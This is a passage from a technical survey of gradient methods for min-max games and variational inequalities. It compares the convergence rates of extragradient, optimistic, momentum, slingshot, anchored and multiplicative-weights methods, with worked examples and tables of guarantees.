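Feng and colleagues also prove that extragradient converges in every unconstrained periodic bilinear game, provided the step size is below 1/L for each game in the cycle. If the game approaches a fixed game over time, both methods converge when the deviations from that fixed game have a finite sum, and extragradient converges even if the deviations only shrink to zero. Reusing a saved gradient is therefore safe when the game changes little between rounds, and a game that reverses completely every round is the opposite extreme.

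### Alternation, momentum, lookahead and consensus

If the players move in turn, they still cycle on xy, but they converge much faster than with simultaneous steps once the game has some curvature. In the game (μ/2)x² + xy − (μ/2)y² with μ = 0.1, alternating steps with η = 0.5 multiply the distance to the equilibrium by 0.95 per step in the long run. They halve it in 14 steps, while simultaneous steps of the best size take 140. For strongly convex-concave games with κ = L/μ, Shugart and Altschuler report that the number of steps needed grows at most as κ^1.5 with alternating steps, compared with κ² for simultaneous steps.

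Momentum adds a multiple β of the previous displacement to each step. Positive β speeds up ordinary minimisation, but on xy it makes matters worse, because it carries the players further along the circle. Gidel and several coauthors proposed negative β in 2019. The players move in turn, with the second using the first's new position:

new x = x − η grad_x f(x, y) + β(x − previous x),

new y = y + η grad_y f(new x, y) + β(y − previous y).

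When the players take turns on xy, using negative momentum with step size η = 0.5 and momentum coefficient β = −0.5, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 0.963 per step in the long run. If both players move at once, no choice of β makes the method converge on this game. On Feng and colleagues' game, whose payoffs alternate over time, negative momentum diverges, as the optimistic method does.

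The speed of negative momentum depends on whether the players update simultaneously or alternately. For simultaneous updates, *On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization* (2020) found that the number of steps near the solution of a strongly convex-concave game grows as κ^1.5, while extragradient needs only order κ. With κ = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 steps instead of 100. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026) proved that the alternating version attains order κ, the best possible for methods that use only gradients. It also gave the method's first global guarantee for general smooth convex-concave games. With η = 1/(5L) and β = −1/2, the average of the squared residuals over T steps is at most 300L²‖z₀ − z*‖²/T, where z₀ is the starting point. A bound on the average covers the best iterate but not the last.

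In lookahead averaging, the players repeatedly take k plain gradient steps from z to a point v, then move only a fraction α of the way from z to v. On xy with η = 0.5, five plain steps from (1, 1) multiply the distance to the solution by 1.75 and turn the players about 133 degrees around it. Moving halfway from the start to that point reduces the distance to about 0.65 times its original value. With k = 2, the new point is z − αη(F(z) + F(w)), where w is the extragradient trial point. Extragradient uses only F(w). A direct calculation shows that lookahead with k = 2 converges on every bilinear game when α is below 2/(4 + η²L²). The calculation relies on linear gradients, so it does not cover convex-concave games in general.

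Consensus optimisation adds a term that both players reduce together, half the squared residual:

z⁺ = z − ηF(z) − γ grad(½‖F(z)‖²).

On the game xy, consensus optimisation adds the term −γz, and with γ = η² its step is identical to extragradient's. The two differ when a game has curvature. When minimising ½x² with η = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, each extragradient step multiplies x by 0.75 and each consensus optimisation step multiplies it by 0.25, because the extra term reinforces the gradient step in consensus optimisation and opposes it in extragradient. Consensus optimisation also requires differentiating the gradient, which on a neural network means a second backward pass. Shugart and Altschuler describe its guarantees as incomplete. They cover bilinear games and neighbourhoods of well-behaved solutions, but not smooth convex-concave games in general.

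| Method on xy with η = 0.5 | New gradients per step | Long-run change in distance per step | Step sizes that converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | 1 | 1.118 | none |
| Proximal point | solves an equation | 0.894 | all |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.901 | below 1 |
| Optimistic method | 1 | 0.707 | below 0.577 |
| Alternating negative momentum, β = −0.5 | 1 | 0.963 | below 1 |
| Lookahead, k = 5, α = 0.5 | 5 | 0.648 | below 0.74 |

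The step size flatters the optimistic method, for which 0.5 is the best choice on this game. Extragradient's best factor is 0.866.

### Slingshot steps

Every method above adds something to gradient descent-ascent. Shugart and Altschuler instead keep the original update and change only the step sizes, α for the first player and β for the second:

new x = x − α grad_x f(x, y), new y = y + β grad_y f(x, y).

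Their "slingshot" schedule for bilinear games works in pairs of rounds. In one round α = h and β = −h, so the second player moves backwards. In the other α = −h and β = h. On xy with h = 0.5, the pair takes (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (0.75, 0.75). From (1, −1) the players first move out to (1.5, −1.5) and then back to (0.75, −0.75). Each round shrinks one diagonal by 1 − h and stretches the other by 1 + h, and the next round swaps them. Every starting point therefore ends up multiplied by

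(1 − h)(1 + h) = 1 − h².

That is a factor of 0.75 for two gradients, compared with 0.901 for extragradient, and the path does not spiral. With h = 1, two rounds reach the equilibrium of xy exactly.

Gradient steps converge on xy from every start only if they are sometimes negative, differ between the players and vary over time. One round multiplies the area of any patch of starting points by 1 + αβ, where α and β are the two players' steps. Convergence requires these areas to shrink to zero, so αβ must be negative in some rounds. This rules out schedules without negative steps, and also schedules that give both players the same step, for which αβ = α². Constant steps of opposite sign fail too, because they stretch one direction by a factor of 1 + √|αβ| in every round.

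Within a pair, the forward and backward moves cancel except for a remainder of order h². Shugart and Altschuler compare this to parallel parking, where driving forwards and then backwards at different angles shifts the car sideways. On a bilinear game, the remainder is exactly one gradient-descent step of size h² on ½‖F‖². The game therefore becomes an ordinary minimisation problem, for which the best step sizes have been standard since the 1950s. They come from the roots of Chebyshev polynomials, which stay as small as possible over a given interval.

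Slingshot steps need far fewer gradients than extragradient on badly conditioned games. If the singular values of the payoff matrix lie between 0.1 and 1, extragradient at its best step size needs about 282 gradients to halve the distance to equilibrium in the slowest direction. Slingshot pairs need 70 with the best constant h and 14 with Chebyshev steps. No method that uses only gradients can guarantee faster convergence on bilinear games than the Chebyshev schedule. But the schedule requires bounds on the singular values in advance, and in this example h ranges from 1.0 to 6.7. A single round can then stretch some directions nearly eightfold before the other round in the pair reverses this, and Shugart and Altschuler expect such steps to be sensitive to rounding and inexact gradients.

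Exact cancellation becomes a fault when gradients are not linear. Consider a loss in x alone that equals ½x² between −1 and 1 and continues as the straight line |x| − ½ outside. On the straight part the gradient is constant, so a step forwards and an equal step backwards return x to where it was, and the method never moves. The schedule for general convex-concave games therefore leaves some net forward motion. A coin toss for each pair selects one of two patterns:

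- α = h and β = −h, then α = 0 and β = h;
- α = −h and β = h, then α = h and β = 0.

Starting from (1, 1) on xy with h = 0.5, the first pattern ends at (0.5, 0.75) and the second at (0.75, 1.5), which is farther from the equilibrium at (0, 0) than the start. On average, the squared distance to the equilibrium falls by 9.4 per cent per pair, half the reduction from an extragradient step, which uses two gradients. The average movement is approximately a consensus optimisation step, but computing it requires no second derivatives.

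For smooth convex-concave games and h below 1/(3L), Shugart and Altschuler bound the expected squared residual, averaged over T pairs, by

2‖z₀ − z*‖² / (h²(1 − 3Lh)T).

This guarantee applies to the best iterate, or to one picked at random from the run, but not to the last iterate. If the game is strongly convex-concave, the last iterate converges linearly in expectation, taking on the order of κ steps.

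### Min-max problems and variational inequalities

Slingshot steps require knowing which variables minimise and which maximise. A general variational inequality has no such division, and extragradient does not use one. Extragradient applies the same rule to every entry of z, as do the optimistic method and momentum with simultaneous updates. *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) proves that, on unconstrained quadratic games, first-order methods that use the division can converge faster than those that ignore it.

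On a quadratic game, any method that treats the players alike satisfies

z_T − z* = p(J)(z₀ − z*)

after T gradients, where J is the Jacobian of F and p is a polynomial of degree at most T with p(0) = 1. To converge quickly on every such game, p must be small at every eigenvalue that J might have. For convex-concave games these eigenvalues fill half a disc of radius L in the complex plane. A method that treats the players differently can use the matrix of second derivatives of f in place of J. That matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and lie between −L and L. The line segment, turned through a right angle, is the straight edge of the half-disc, and a polynomial can be smaller on the edge than on the whole.

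Slingshot steps guarantee a residual of at most L‖z₀ − z*‖/(T + 1), while no method that treats the players alike can guarantee less than about 2.6L‖z₀ − z*‖/T for large T. Methods that treat the players alike therefore need more gradients for the same accuracy, by a constant factor of about 2.6. For strongly convex-concave quadratics the factor is about 1.3. The lower bounds hold even for methods that adjust their steps to the gradients they observe, so tuning extragradient cannot close the gap. Shugart and Altschuler leave open whether the gap is larger for convex-concave games that are not quadratic.

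## Last-iterate and average-iterate guarantees

The convergence factors above all come from one game, f(x, y) = xy. A guarantee for every monotone game with Lipschitz constant L must also cover games with much weaker coupling, where the players circle the equilibrium for a long time. In such games, the average of the points in a long extragradient run can be much closer to equilibrium than the last point. This gap arises from repeating the same update at every step, although a 2020 theorem had made it seem inherent to keeping the last iterate.

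### Regret and the average

A player's regret is what the player loses over a run compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the players choose (x₁, y₁), …, (x_T, y_T), the first player's regret is

Σ f(x_t, y_t) − (minimum over x of Σ f(x, y_t)),

and the second player's is

(maximum over y of Σ f(x_t, y)) − Σ f(x_t, y_t).

When we add the two, the payoffs from actual play cancel. What remains is how well the best fixed y would have done against x₁, …, x_T, minus how well the best fixed x would have done against y₁, …, y_T. Since f is convex in x, the average of the values f(x_t, y) is at least f(x̄, y), where x̄ is the average of the x_t. Since f is concave in y, the average of the values f(x, y_t) is at most f(x, ȳ). Dividing by T therefore gives

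gap of (x̄, ȳ) ≤ (sum of the two regrets) / T.

If both players' regrets grow more slowly than T, their average strategies approach equilibrium. A method whose regret grows this slowly against every opponent is called a "no-regret" method.

This bound does not require the players' strategies to converge. Suppose the players in matching pennies repeatedly cycle through the corners (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the direction in which gradient steps turn them. The first player's losses are 1, −1, 1 and −1, which add up to zero. The second player's choices also add up to zero, so any fixed x would have given the first player the same total loss. The same holds with the roles reversed. Both regrets are therefore zero after each full cycle, and the average is the equilibrium (0, 0). Yet at every corner one of the players could gain 2 by switching sides, the largest gap possible in this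 game.

### The rate of the average

For gradient descent-ascent on a bounded set, expanding the squared distance to any allowed point v gives

2ηF(z_t)·(z_t − v) ≤ ‖z_t − v‖² − ‖z_{t+1} − v‖² + η²‖F(z_t)‖².

When we sum over T steps, the distances cancel in pairs. Let R be the largest distance from the starting point to an allowed point, and G the largest length of F. The sum of F(z_t)·(z_t − v), which is at least the players' combined regret against v, is therefore at most R²/(2η) + ηTG²/2. The step size η = R/(G√T) minimizes this bound, and dividing by T then shows that the gap of the average is at most RG/√T. So when the variables are bounded, the average iterate of plain gradient steps approaches an equilibrium, even though the iterates cycle.

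The term η²‖F(z_t)‖² slows the average down, and extragradient's trial step removes it. Repeating the proof of Korpelevich's theorem with any allowed point v in place of the solution gives

2ηF(w_t)·(w_t − v) ≤ ‖z_t − v‖² − ‖z_{t+1} − v‖² − (1 − η²L²)‖z_t − w_t‖².

With η = 1/L the last term disappears. The combined regret at the trial points is then at most LR²/2 for any number of steps T, so the average of those points has a gap of at most LR²/(2T). Arkadi Nemirovski proved the O(1/T) rate in 2004 for a generalisation of extragradient. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020) report in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* that Nemirovski also derived a matching lower bound from older results on convex minimisation. Under this bound, no method that uses only gradients can guarantee a gap smaller than order 1/T, at least while the number of steps does not exceed the number of variables.

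The constant regret bound holds when both players use extragradient. Against an arbitrary opponent, a learner receives one gradient per round, at the point it plays, but extragradient needs two. Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel (2022) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities* that extragradient is therefore not a no-regret method, whereas the optimistic method is.

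### The last iterate of extragradient

Korpelevich's theorem shows that the last iterate converges but gives no rate. Half of a rate follows from the main inequality of its proof. Without constraints the trial step has length η‖F(z_t)‖. Adding up the inequality over T steps therefore bounds the sum of the squared residuals by D²/(η²(1 − η²L²)), where D is the distance from the starting point to a solution. The smallest of T numbers is at most their average, so the best iterate satisfies

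‖F(z)‖² ≤ D²/(η²(1 − η²L²)T).

To extend this to the last iterate, one must show that the residual does not rise again after its low point. Golowich and colleagues did so under an extra assumption, that the Jacobian of F is also Lipschitz, with some constant Λ. The residual can then grow only by a tiny factor per step, and they prove that

‖F(z_T)‖ ≤ 2D/(η√T)

when η is at most 1/(30L) and at most 5/(ΛD).

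This O(1/√T) rate for the residual is equivalent to an O(1/T) rate for its square, so a residual ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. For convex-concave f, the gap is at most F(z)·(z − v) for the worst deviation v, and so at most the residual times the largest distance the players may move. The last iterate's gap therefore shrinks as O(1/√T), while the average's gap shrinks as O(1/T).

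### Games on which the last iterate is slow

The games f(x, y) = νxy show that the difference between the two rates is real. An extragradient step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 − η²ν² + η⁴ν⁴, and the residual is ν times the distance. The residual starts small if ν is very small, and the distance shrinks quickly if ν is large, so the worst case for a run of T steps lies in between, at ν = 1/(η√T). There the squared distance falls only to about 1/e of its starting value by the end, and the squared residual is about D²/(eη²T).

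With η = 0.5, D = 1 and 100 steps, the worst coupling is 0.2 and the final residual is 0.122. With 10,000 steps, the worst coupling is 0.02 and the final residual is 0.0121, about a tenth as large after 100 times as many steps. Extragradient converges linearly on each of these games, but the worst game changes with the length of the run. The averages of the same two runs have smaller residuals, 0.030 and 0.00011, because points on opposite sides of the circle cancel.

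Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order for the class of 1-stationary canonical linear iterative methods. On a game with a linear operator F(z) = Az + b, such a method computes each new point from the previous one by the same linear rule, whose matrix is a polynomial in A. If the polynomial has degree k, the squared residual after T steps is at least L²D²/(20Tk²) on some game. The class includes extragradient, with k = 2, and methods that take several trial steps or cycle through a fixed list of step sizes. Golowich and colleagues also show that extragradient with shrinking steps does no better. A companion paper, *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis, 2020), extends the lower bound to methods that use a fixed number of past points, such as the optimistic method. It also proves a matching upper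 bound of order 1/√T on the optimistic method's gap, again assuming a Lipschitz Jacobian.

The bound does not apply to averaging because the averaging rule changes over time. The newest point has weight 1/2 at the second step and 1/1000 at the thousandth.

### The residual never rises

Golowich and colleagues believed that extragradient's last-iterate rate needed the Jacobian assumption and left the question open. The assumption excludes some simple games. For example, the earlier loss that equals ½x² between −1 and 1 and continues as a straight line has a Lipschitz gradient, but the slope of the gradient jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1, so no Λ exists. Gorbunov and colleagues showed that the assumption is unnecessary by proving that extragradient's residual never increases when the problem has no constraints.

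A short proof uses two inequalities. The step gives z⁺ − z = −ηF(w) and z⁺ − w = η(F(z) − F(w)). Monotonicity, applied to z and z⁺, therefore means that

(F(z) − F(z⁺))·F(w) ≥ 0,

and the Lipschitz bound, applied to w and z⁺, means that

‖F(z⁺) − F(w)‖² ≤ η²L²‖F(z) − F(w)‖².

Expanding the squares around F(w) gives

‖F(z)‖² − ‖F(z⁺)‖² = ‖F(z) − F(w)‖² − ‖F(z⁺) − F(w)‖² + 2(F(z) − F(z⁺))·F(w).

The two inequalities imply that the right side is at least (1 − η²L²)‖F(z) − F(w)‖², which is nonnegative for η up to 1/L. The last iterate therefore has the smallest residual, so the best-iterate bound applies to it. With η = 1/(√2L), the squared residual after K steps is at most 4L²D²/(K + 1). On the family νxy with the same step size, the worst squared residual is about 0.74L²D²/K, so the constant 4 in the bound is at most about five times too large.

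### Proofs by computer search

The proof is short once one knows which inequalities to add, and Gorbunov and colleagues found them by computer. They used performance estimation, which treats the worst case of an algorithm as an optimisation problem, here maximising the rise in the squared residual over one extragradient step. The unknown is the whole operator F, but the step depends on F only at z and w, and the new residual only at z⁺. They could therefore replace F by one unknown vector for each of these points and for the solution, and require every pair to satisfy the monotonicity and Lipschitz inequalities. All the conditions are linear in the inner products of these vectors, so the problem is a semidefinite programme, which is similar to a linear programme but has a matrix as its unknown, and standard software can solve it.

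The software also returns a weight for each inequality, and adding the inequalities multiplied by their weights gives a proof. In the tests of Gorbunov and colleagues, the largest possible rise was zero up to rounding, and three inequalities had almost all the weight. Two were the inequalities above, and the third, monotonicity between w and z⁺, turns out to be unnecessary. A numerical solution alone would cover only the step sizes tested, so the remaining work was to replace the numerical weights with formulas and check the algebra by hand.

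The same search found that the residual can rise if the real step is at most half as long as the trial step. The residual can also rise if it is measured at the trial points instead of at z.

For the optimistic method, the residual at z can rise even with equal steps. Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel found numerically that the possible rise shrinks as the run goes on, which suggested that some extra term was making up the difference. By studying the solver's weights they found it. If w is the trial point whose gradient last moved z, then

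‖F(z)‖² + 2‖F(z) − F(w)‖²

never increases for η up to √2/(3L). With η = 1/(3L), this gives a squared residual of at most 123L²D²/(N + 32) after N steps, without any condition on the Jacobian. The constant is loose: at N = 50 the computer's own bound is about twenty times smaller. The way of writing the method also mattered. Inequalities between neighbouring steps were enough in the form with two sequences, z and w, but in the single-line form the numerical bound stopped improving after a few steps.

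### Constraints

Constraints on the variables break these proofs, because F need not vanish at the solution. Cai and colleagues, who settled the constrained case in 2022, first had to find a quantity that never increases. Even in bilinear games, the gap and the natural residual (the distance that a projected gradient step moves the point) can increase from one step to the next. The adjusted residual described earlier, which discards the part of F that pushes against the boundary, never increases under extragradient.

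They proved this with sum-of-squares programming, which extends the same idea to polynomials of higher degree. To show that a polynomial is never negative under some conditions, the computer looks for a combination of the conditions that turns it into a sum of squares. The first proof used an identity of degree eight in 27 variables. Cai and colleagues later reduced the degree to two by rewriting the adjusted residual with auxiliary vectors. For the optimistic method, they searched a family of candidate measures until the computer found one that decreases.

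With a constant step size, the last iterate of both methods has a gap of order 1/√T on any convex set. This rate matches the lower bound in its dependence on T, L and the starting distance. Even for zero-sum matrix games, no earlier last-iterate rate held uniformly over all games, because the known linear rates depend on a constant that can be exponentially small in the size of the game. Some special classes do have linear rates. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a multiplayer family that generalises matching pennies.

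Cai and colleagues also give a reason, unrelated to storage, to care about the last iterate. If the algorithm models how people or firms adjust to one another, only the last iterate describes where the system is, because the average doesn't describe anyone's behaviour at any time.

### Anchoring

Anchoring adds a pull towards the starting point z₀ to each step, and the pull fades as the run continues. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, combined it with extragradient:

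w = z + β(z₀ − z) − αF(z),

z⁺ = z + β(z₀ − z) − αF(w),

where α is the step size and β = 1/(k + 2) at step k. The idea of averaging with the starting point goes back to a method for fixed-point problems that B. Halpern published in 1967.

The first line is the same as a plain gradient step of size α on the operator

F(z) + (β/α)(z − z₀).

The added term gives both players' losses curvature that damps rotation, which makes the operator strongly monotone with constant β/α. A constant pull would move the solution. For example, on xy with a starting point of (1, 1), a constant pull of 0.1 would make the players settle at (−0.09, 0.11) instead of (0, 0).

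A rough calculation shows why the fading pull gives a fast rate. For a fixed pull of strength μ, the solution z_μ satisfies F(z_μ) = −μ(z_μ − z₀). Monotonicity implies that z_μ is no farther from z₀ than the true solution is, so if D is the distance from z₀ to the true solution, the residual at z_μ is at most μD. Extragradient gets close to z_μ in order L/μ steps. After k steps, the pull can therefore be reduced to order L/k, which leaves a residual of order LD/k.

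The actual proof follows a single quantity from step to step:

V = A‖F(z)‖² + B F(z)·(z − z₀),

with A = α(k + 1)(k + 2)/2 and B = k + 1. The same two inequalities as before, monotonicity between successive points and the Lipschitz bound between w and z⁺, show that V never increases if the step size shrinks slightly according to a fixed formula. At the start, V = α‖F(z₀)‖², which is at most αL²D². Later, monotonicity gives F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0, so F(z)·(z − z₀) is at least −‖F(z)‖D. Hence

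A‖F(z)‖² − BD‖F(z)‖ ≤ αL²D²,

where α on the right is the first step size. Since A grows like k² and B only like k, the residual must shrink at least as fast as 1/k. If α starts at 0.618/L and falls towards 0.437/L, Yoon and Ryu obtain

‖F(z_k)‖² ≤ 27L²D²/((k + 1)(k + 2)).

A constant step of 1/(8L) also works, but the proof is harder and the constant is 260.

Yoon and Ryu also prove that this order is the best possible. For any N, there is a bilinear game on which every deterministic gradient method has a squared residual of at least L²D²/(2⌊N/2⌋ + 1)² after N gradients, where ⌊N/2⌋ is N/2 rounded down. This bound is about L²D²/N² and also applies to methods that update the two players separately.

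Lee and Kim (2021), in *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, reduced the constant to 4. Their fast extragradient method uses β = 1/(k + 1), a full step of 1/L and a trial step shortened by the factor 1 − β. For monotone games it guarantees

‖F(z_k)‖² ≤ 4L²D²/k².

On the objective xy, starting from (1, 0), the method moves to (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1/3, 1/3), (0, 0), (1/5, 1/5) and (0, 1/3). It reaches the solution at step 4, but the pull toward the starting point then moves it away, so the residual does not fall at every step. The residual equals the bound at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on.

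Lee and Kim describe their constant as about four times the lower bound, but they count steps, and each step uses two gradients. After N gradients, the squared residual is at most 16L²D²/N², so the residual is at most 4LD/N. Shugart and Altschuler proved a lower bound of about 2.6LD/N for methods that treat the players alike, so no such method can improve on 4LD/N by more than a factor of about 1.5.

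### Anchoring with one gradient per step

*Halpern-Type Accelerated and Splitting Algorithms For Monotone Inclusions* (Tran-Dinh and Luo, 2021) applies anchoring to Popov's method, so the trial step reuses the gradient from the previous trial point. The proof adds a multiple of the squared distance between z and the previous trial point to Yoon and Ryu's V, similar to the correction term needed for the optimistic method. The squared residual is at most about 90L²D²/((k + 1)(k + 2)). For the same number of gradient evaluations, this guarantee is slightly better than Yoon and Ryu's and worse than Lee and Kim's.

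Their step size changes at every step by a recursive formula. Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method*, propose a family of methods, GOMA, that needs only one constant:

w⁺ = βz₀ + (1 − β)z − γF(w),

z⁺ = βz₀ + (1 − β)z − ηF(w⁺),

with β = 2/(k + 6). The trial step γ and the real step η can differ. In one version η is constant and γ = (1 − β)η, so the trial step starts at two-thirds of the real step and grows towards it. For η below 1/(2√3L), Sohrabi and colleagues prove that

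‖F(z_k)‖² ≤ (16/η² + 72L²)D²/(k + 6)².

The constant approaches 264L² as η approaches its limit. In the opposite version, with a constant trial step and a growing real step, the constant is about 781L². Both are larger than Tran-Dinh and Luo's, so without noise the method's advantage is simpler tuning. The method is mainly intended for training with noisy gradients.

| Method | New gradients per step | Measure | Guarantee after T steps | Iterate |
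|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent, bounded set | 1 | Gap | RG/√T | Average |
| Extragradient | 2 | Gap | LR²/(2T) | Average of trial points |
| Extragradient | 2 | Gap | Order 1/√T | Last |
| Extragradient | 2 | Squared residual | 4L²D²/(T + 1) | Last |
| Optimistic method | 1 | Squared residual | 123L²D²/(T + 32) | Last |
| Anchored extragradient | 2 | Squared residual | 27L²D²/((T + 1)(T + 2)) | Last |
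| Fast extragradient | 2 | Squared residual | 4L²D²/T² | Last |
| Anchored Popov | 1 | Squared residual | About 90L²D²/((T + 1)(T + 2)) | Last |
| GOMA | 1 | Squared residual | 264L²D²/(T + 6)² | Last |

### Is the last iterate inherently slower?

In the worst case, the averages of extragradient and the optimistic method reach a gap of order 1/T, while their last iterates reach only 1/√T. Lower bounds rule out a faster last-iterate rate for any method that repeats one fixed linear rule. Anchoring lies outside this class because its pull toward the starting point changes at every step. The last iterate of fast extragradient has a residual of at most 2LD/T, so its gap, for deviations of limited length, is also of order 1/T. This is Nemirovski's optimal rate, attained without averaging.

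That argument assumes no constraints. Tran-Dinh and Luo also give anchored methods for constrained problems, with a rate of 1/k for a residual that accounts for the constraints. Like the proximal point method, these methods require an implicit step on F, so each step can take much more computation than evaluating a gradient.

Anchoring also gives up the linear convergence that extragradient has on a fixed game such as xy. The anchored bound there is exact and shrinks only as 1/k. Starting from distance 1, extragradient with its best step size is 0.0024 from the solution after 42 steps, while fast extragradient is 0.048 away. Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel defend the simpler methods on these grounds. With the same step-size rule, the optimistic method converges linearly on strongly monotone games and sublinearly on merely monotone ones, whereas using the optimal methods requires knowing in advance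 which kind of game it is. They add that anchoring does not carry over easily to online learning, and that in non-monotone games the pull toward the anchor can draw the iterates to a bad stationary point for as long as it outweighs the negative curvature there.

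## Games over mixed strategies

In a matrix game, each player's mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move. Extragradient works in these games if each step ends with a projection onto the set of mixed strategies, but its guarantees depend on a Lipschitz constant L that is measured in Euclidean distance and can grow with the number of moves. If every payoff lies between −1 and 1 and each player has 1,000 moves, L can be as large as 1,000. Euclidean distance also gives the same size to a rise from 0.5 to 0.51 as to a rise from 0.001 to 0.011, although the second makes a move eleven times as likely. The methods in this section compare probabilities by their ratios instead.

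### Mirror descent and mirror-prox

A projected gradient step from z goes to the allowed point u that minimises

ηF(z)·u + ½‖u − z‖².

Mirror descent replaces the second term with another measure of distance. For probabilities the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(u, z) = Σ u_i ln(u_i/z_i),

which is zero when u = z and positive otherwise. For a pair of strategies we add the two players' divergences. If ℓ_i is the expected loss of move i against the opponent's current mixture, the minimiser is

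new x_i = x_i exp(−ηℓ_i) / Σ_j x_j exp(−ηℓ_j).

The multiplicative weights method multiplies each move's probability by a factor that depends on the move's loss, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. It needs no projection, and a positive probability never becomes exactly zero.

Mirror-prox, Nemirovski's 2004 generalisation of extragradient, uses this kind of step for both the trial point w and the next point z⁺:

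w_i ∝ z_i exp(−ηF_i(z)),

z⁺_i ∝ z_i exp(−ηF_i(w)).

The sign ∝ means that each player rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start at (½, ¼, ¼), playing rock too often, and use step size η = 1. The expected losses of rock, paper and scissors are then (0, −¼, ¼). The trial step multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e^0.25 and e^−0.25, which gives (0.492, 0.316, 0.192) after rescaling. Against an opponent at the trial point, the losses are (0.124, −0.301, 0.176). Applying these losses to the starting point (½, ¼, ¼) gives (0.447, 0.341, 0.212).

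| Point | Rock, paper, scissors | KL divergence from equilibrium, per player | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.057 | 0.50 |
| After plain multiplicative weights | 0.492, 0.316, 0.192 | 0.072 | 0.60 |
| After mirror-prox | 0.447, 0.341, 0.212 | 0.045 | 0.47 |

The plain step shifts weight from scissors to paper because rock is overplayed, but it barely reduces rock. At the trial point, paper is common enough that rock loses on average, so the real step also reduces rock.

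Korpelevich's argument carries over with KL divergence in place of squared distance. For every equilibrium z*,

KL(z*, z⁺) ≤ KL(z*, z) − (1 − η²L²) KL(w, z),

where L is now the largest absolute payoff, however many moves there are. With η = 1/L and a uniform start, the average of the trial points has a gap of at most L(ln n + ln m)/T, where n and m are the numbers of moves. With 1,000 moves each and payoffs up to 1, that is 13.8/T. The corresponding bound for ordinary extragradient can be as large as 1,000/T.

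### Multiplicative weights without a trial step

The plain method moves away from equilibrium, and a short calculation shows why. One step changes a player's divergence from the equilibrium strategy x* by exactly

ηx*·ℓ + ln Σ x_i exp(−ηℓ_i).

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so this change is at least η(x* − x)·ℓ. The two players' changes sum to at least ηF(z)·(z* − z). If the equilibrium gives every move a positive probability, each player is indifferent between all moves when the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, and F(z)·(z* − z) is zero. In that case the total divergence never falls, and it rises unless both players are already indifferent.

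Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved this outward movement for games whose equilibrium uses every move. Play converges towards the boundary of the strategy space, so some moves are almost never played. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends the negative result to almost all zero-sum games by showing that play does not stay within a moderate range of the equilibrium. The averages still converge, because multiplicative weights is a no-regret method.

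### The optimistic form

Optimistic multiplicative weights, like Popov's method, takes its trial step using the previous round's losses, so it needs only one new loss vector per round. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that its last iterate converges when the equilibrium is unique, but they did not establish a rate, and their proof required an extremely small step size.

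Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, removed both limitations. They proved that the KL divergence shrinks linearly when the equilibrium is unique, with one fixed step size for every game. They also proved that the projected optimistic gradient method converges linearly in bilinear games on any region with flat sides, even when the equilibrium is not unique. On a region with a curved boundary, they constructed a bilinear game where convergence is not linear. The projected method was generally faster in their experiments, although multiplicative weights is often thought better suited to probabilities.

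The speed of "linear" convergence depends on the game. Let δ be the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives to any move. In their 2025 comparison of best, random and last iterates, Cai and colleagues report that the known bound has the form C exp(−T/C), where C is at least of order e^(1/δ). For δ = 0.01, e^(1/δ) is about 10⁴³, so the bound is useless for any run that a computer could finish. No sharper analysis can remove the dependence on the game.

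### Algorithms that cannot forget

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) proved this using a game with two moves per player. The first player chooses a row, the second chooses a column, and the first loses the amount shown.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the first player chooses row 1 with probability 1/(1 + δ), and the second chooses column 1 with probability just under 1/2. For δ = 0.01, these probabilities are 0.990 and 0.495.

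Optimistic multiplicative weights can be written as

x_i ∝ exp(−η(total past loss of move i + its latest loss)).

Every past loss counts equally, however old. From an even start, play goes through three stages:

- At first the first player still plays row 2 fairly often, which makes column 2 much better for the second player. Column 1 becomes rare, so row 1 becomes the better row and the first player moves towards it.
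- Once row 1 has a probability above 1/(1 + δ), column 1 is the better column, but by at most δ per round. The second player therefore needs on the order of 1/δ rounds to get back to an even mixture. All this time row 1 is clearly better than row 2, and its lead in total loss grows to order 1/δ.
- When the second player passes the equilibrium mixture, row 2 becomes the better row. The first player ought to start using it, but has to cancel the accumulated lead first, which again takes on the order of 1/δ rounds. Meanwhile column 1 becomes more and more common, and the gap reaches a constant size.

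Probabilities become extreme even for δ = 0.01. For small steps, play nearly conserves the total KL divergence from equilibrium, so the extremes can be calculated directly. The probability of column 1 falls to about 0.07, and with η = 0.1 it takes at least 2,500 rounds to return. By then the probability of row 2 is below 10⁻³⁰. Row 2 takes more than 1,500 further rounds to recover, during which the probability of column 1 rises to about 0.92 and the gap to about 0.43.

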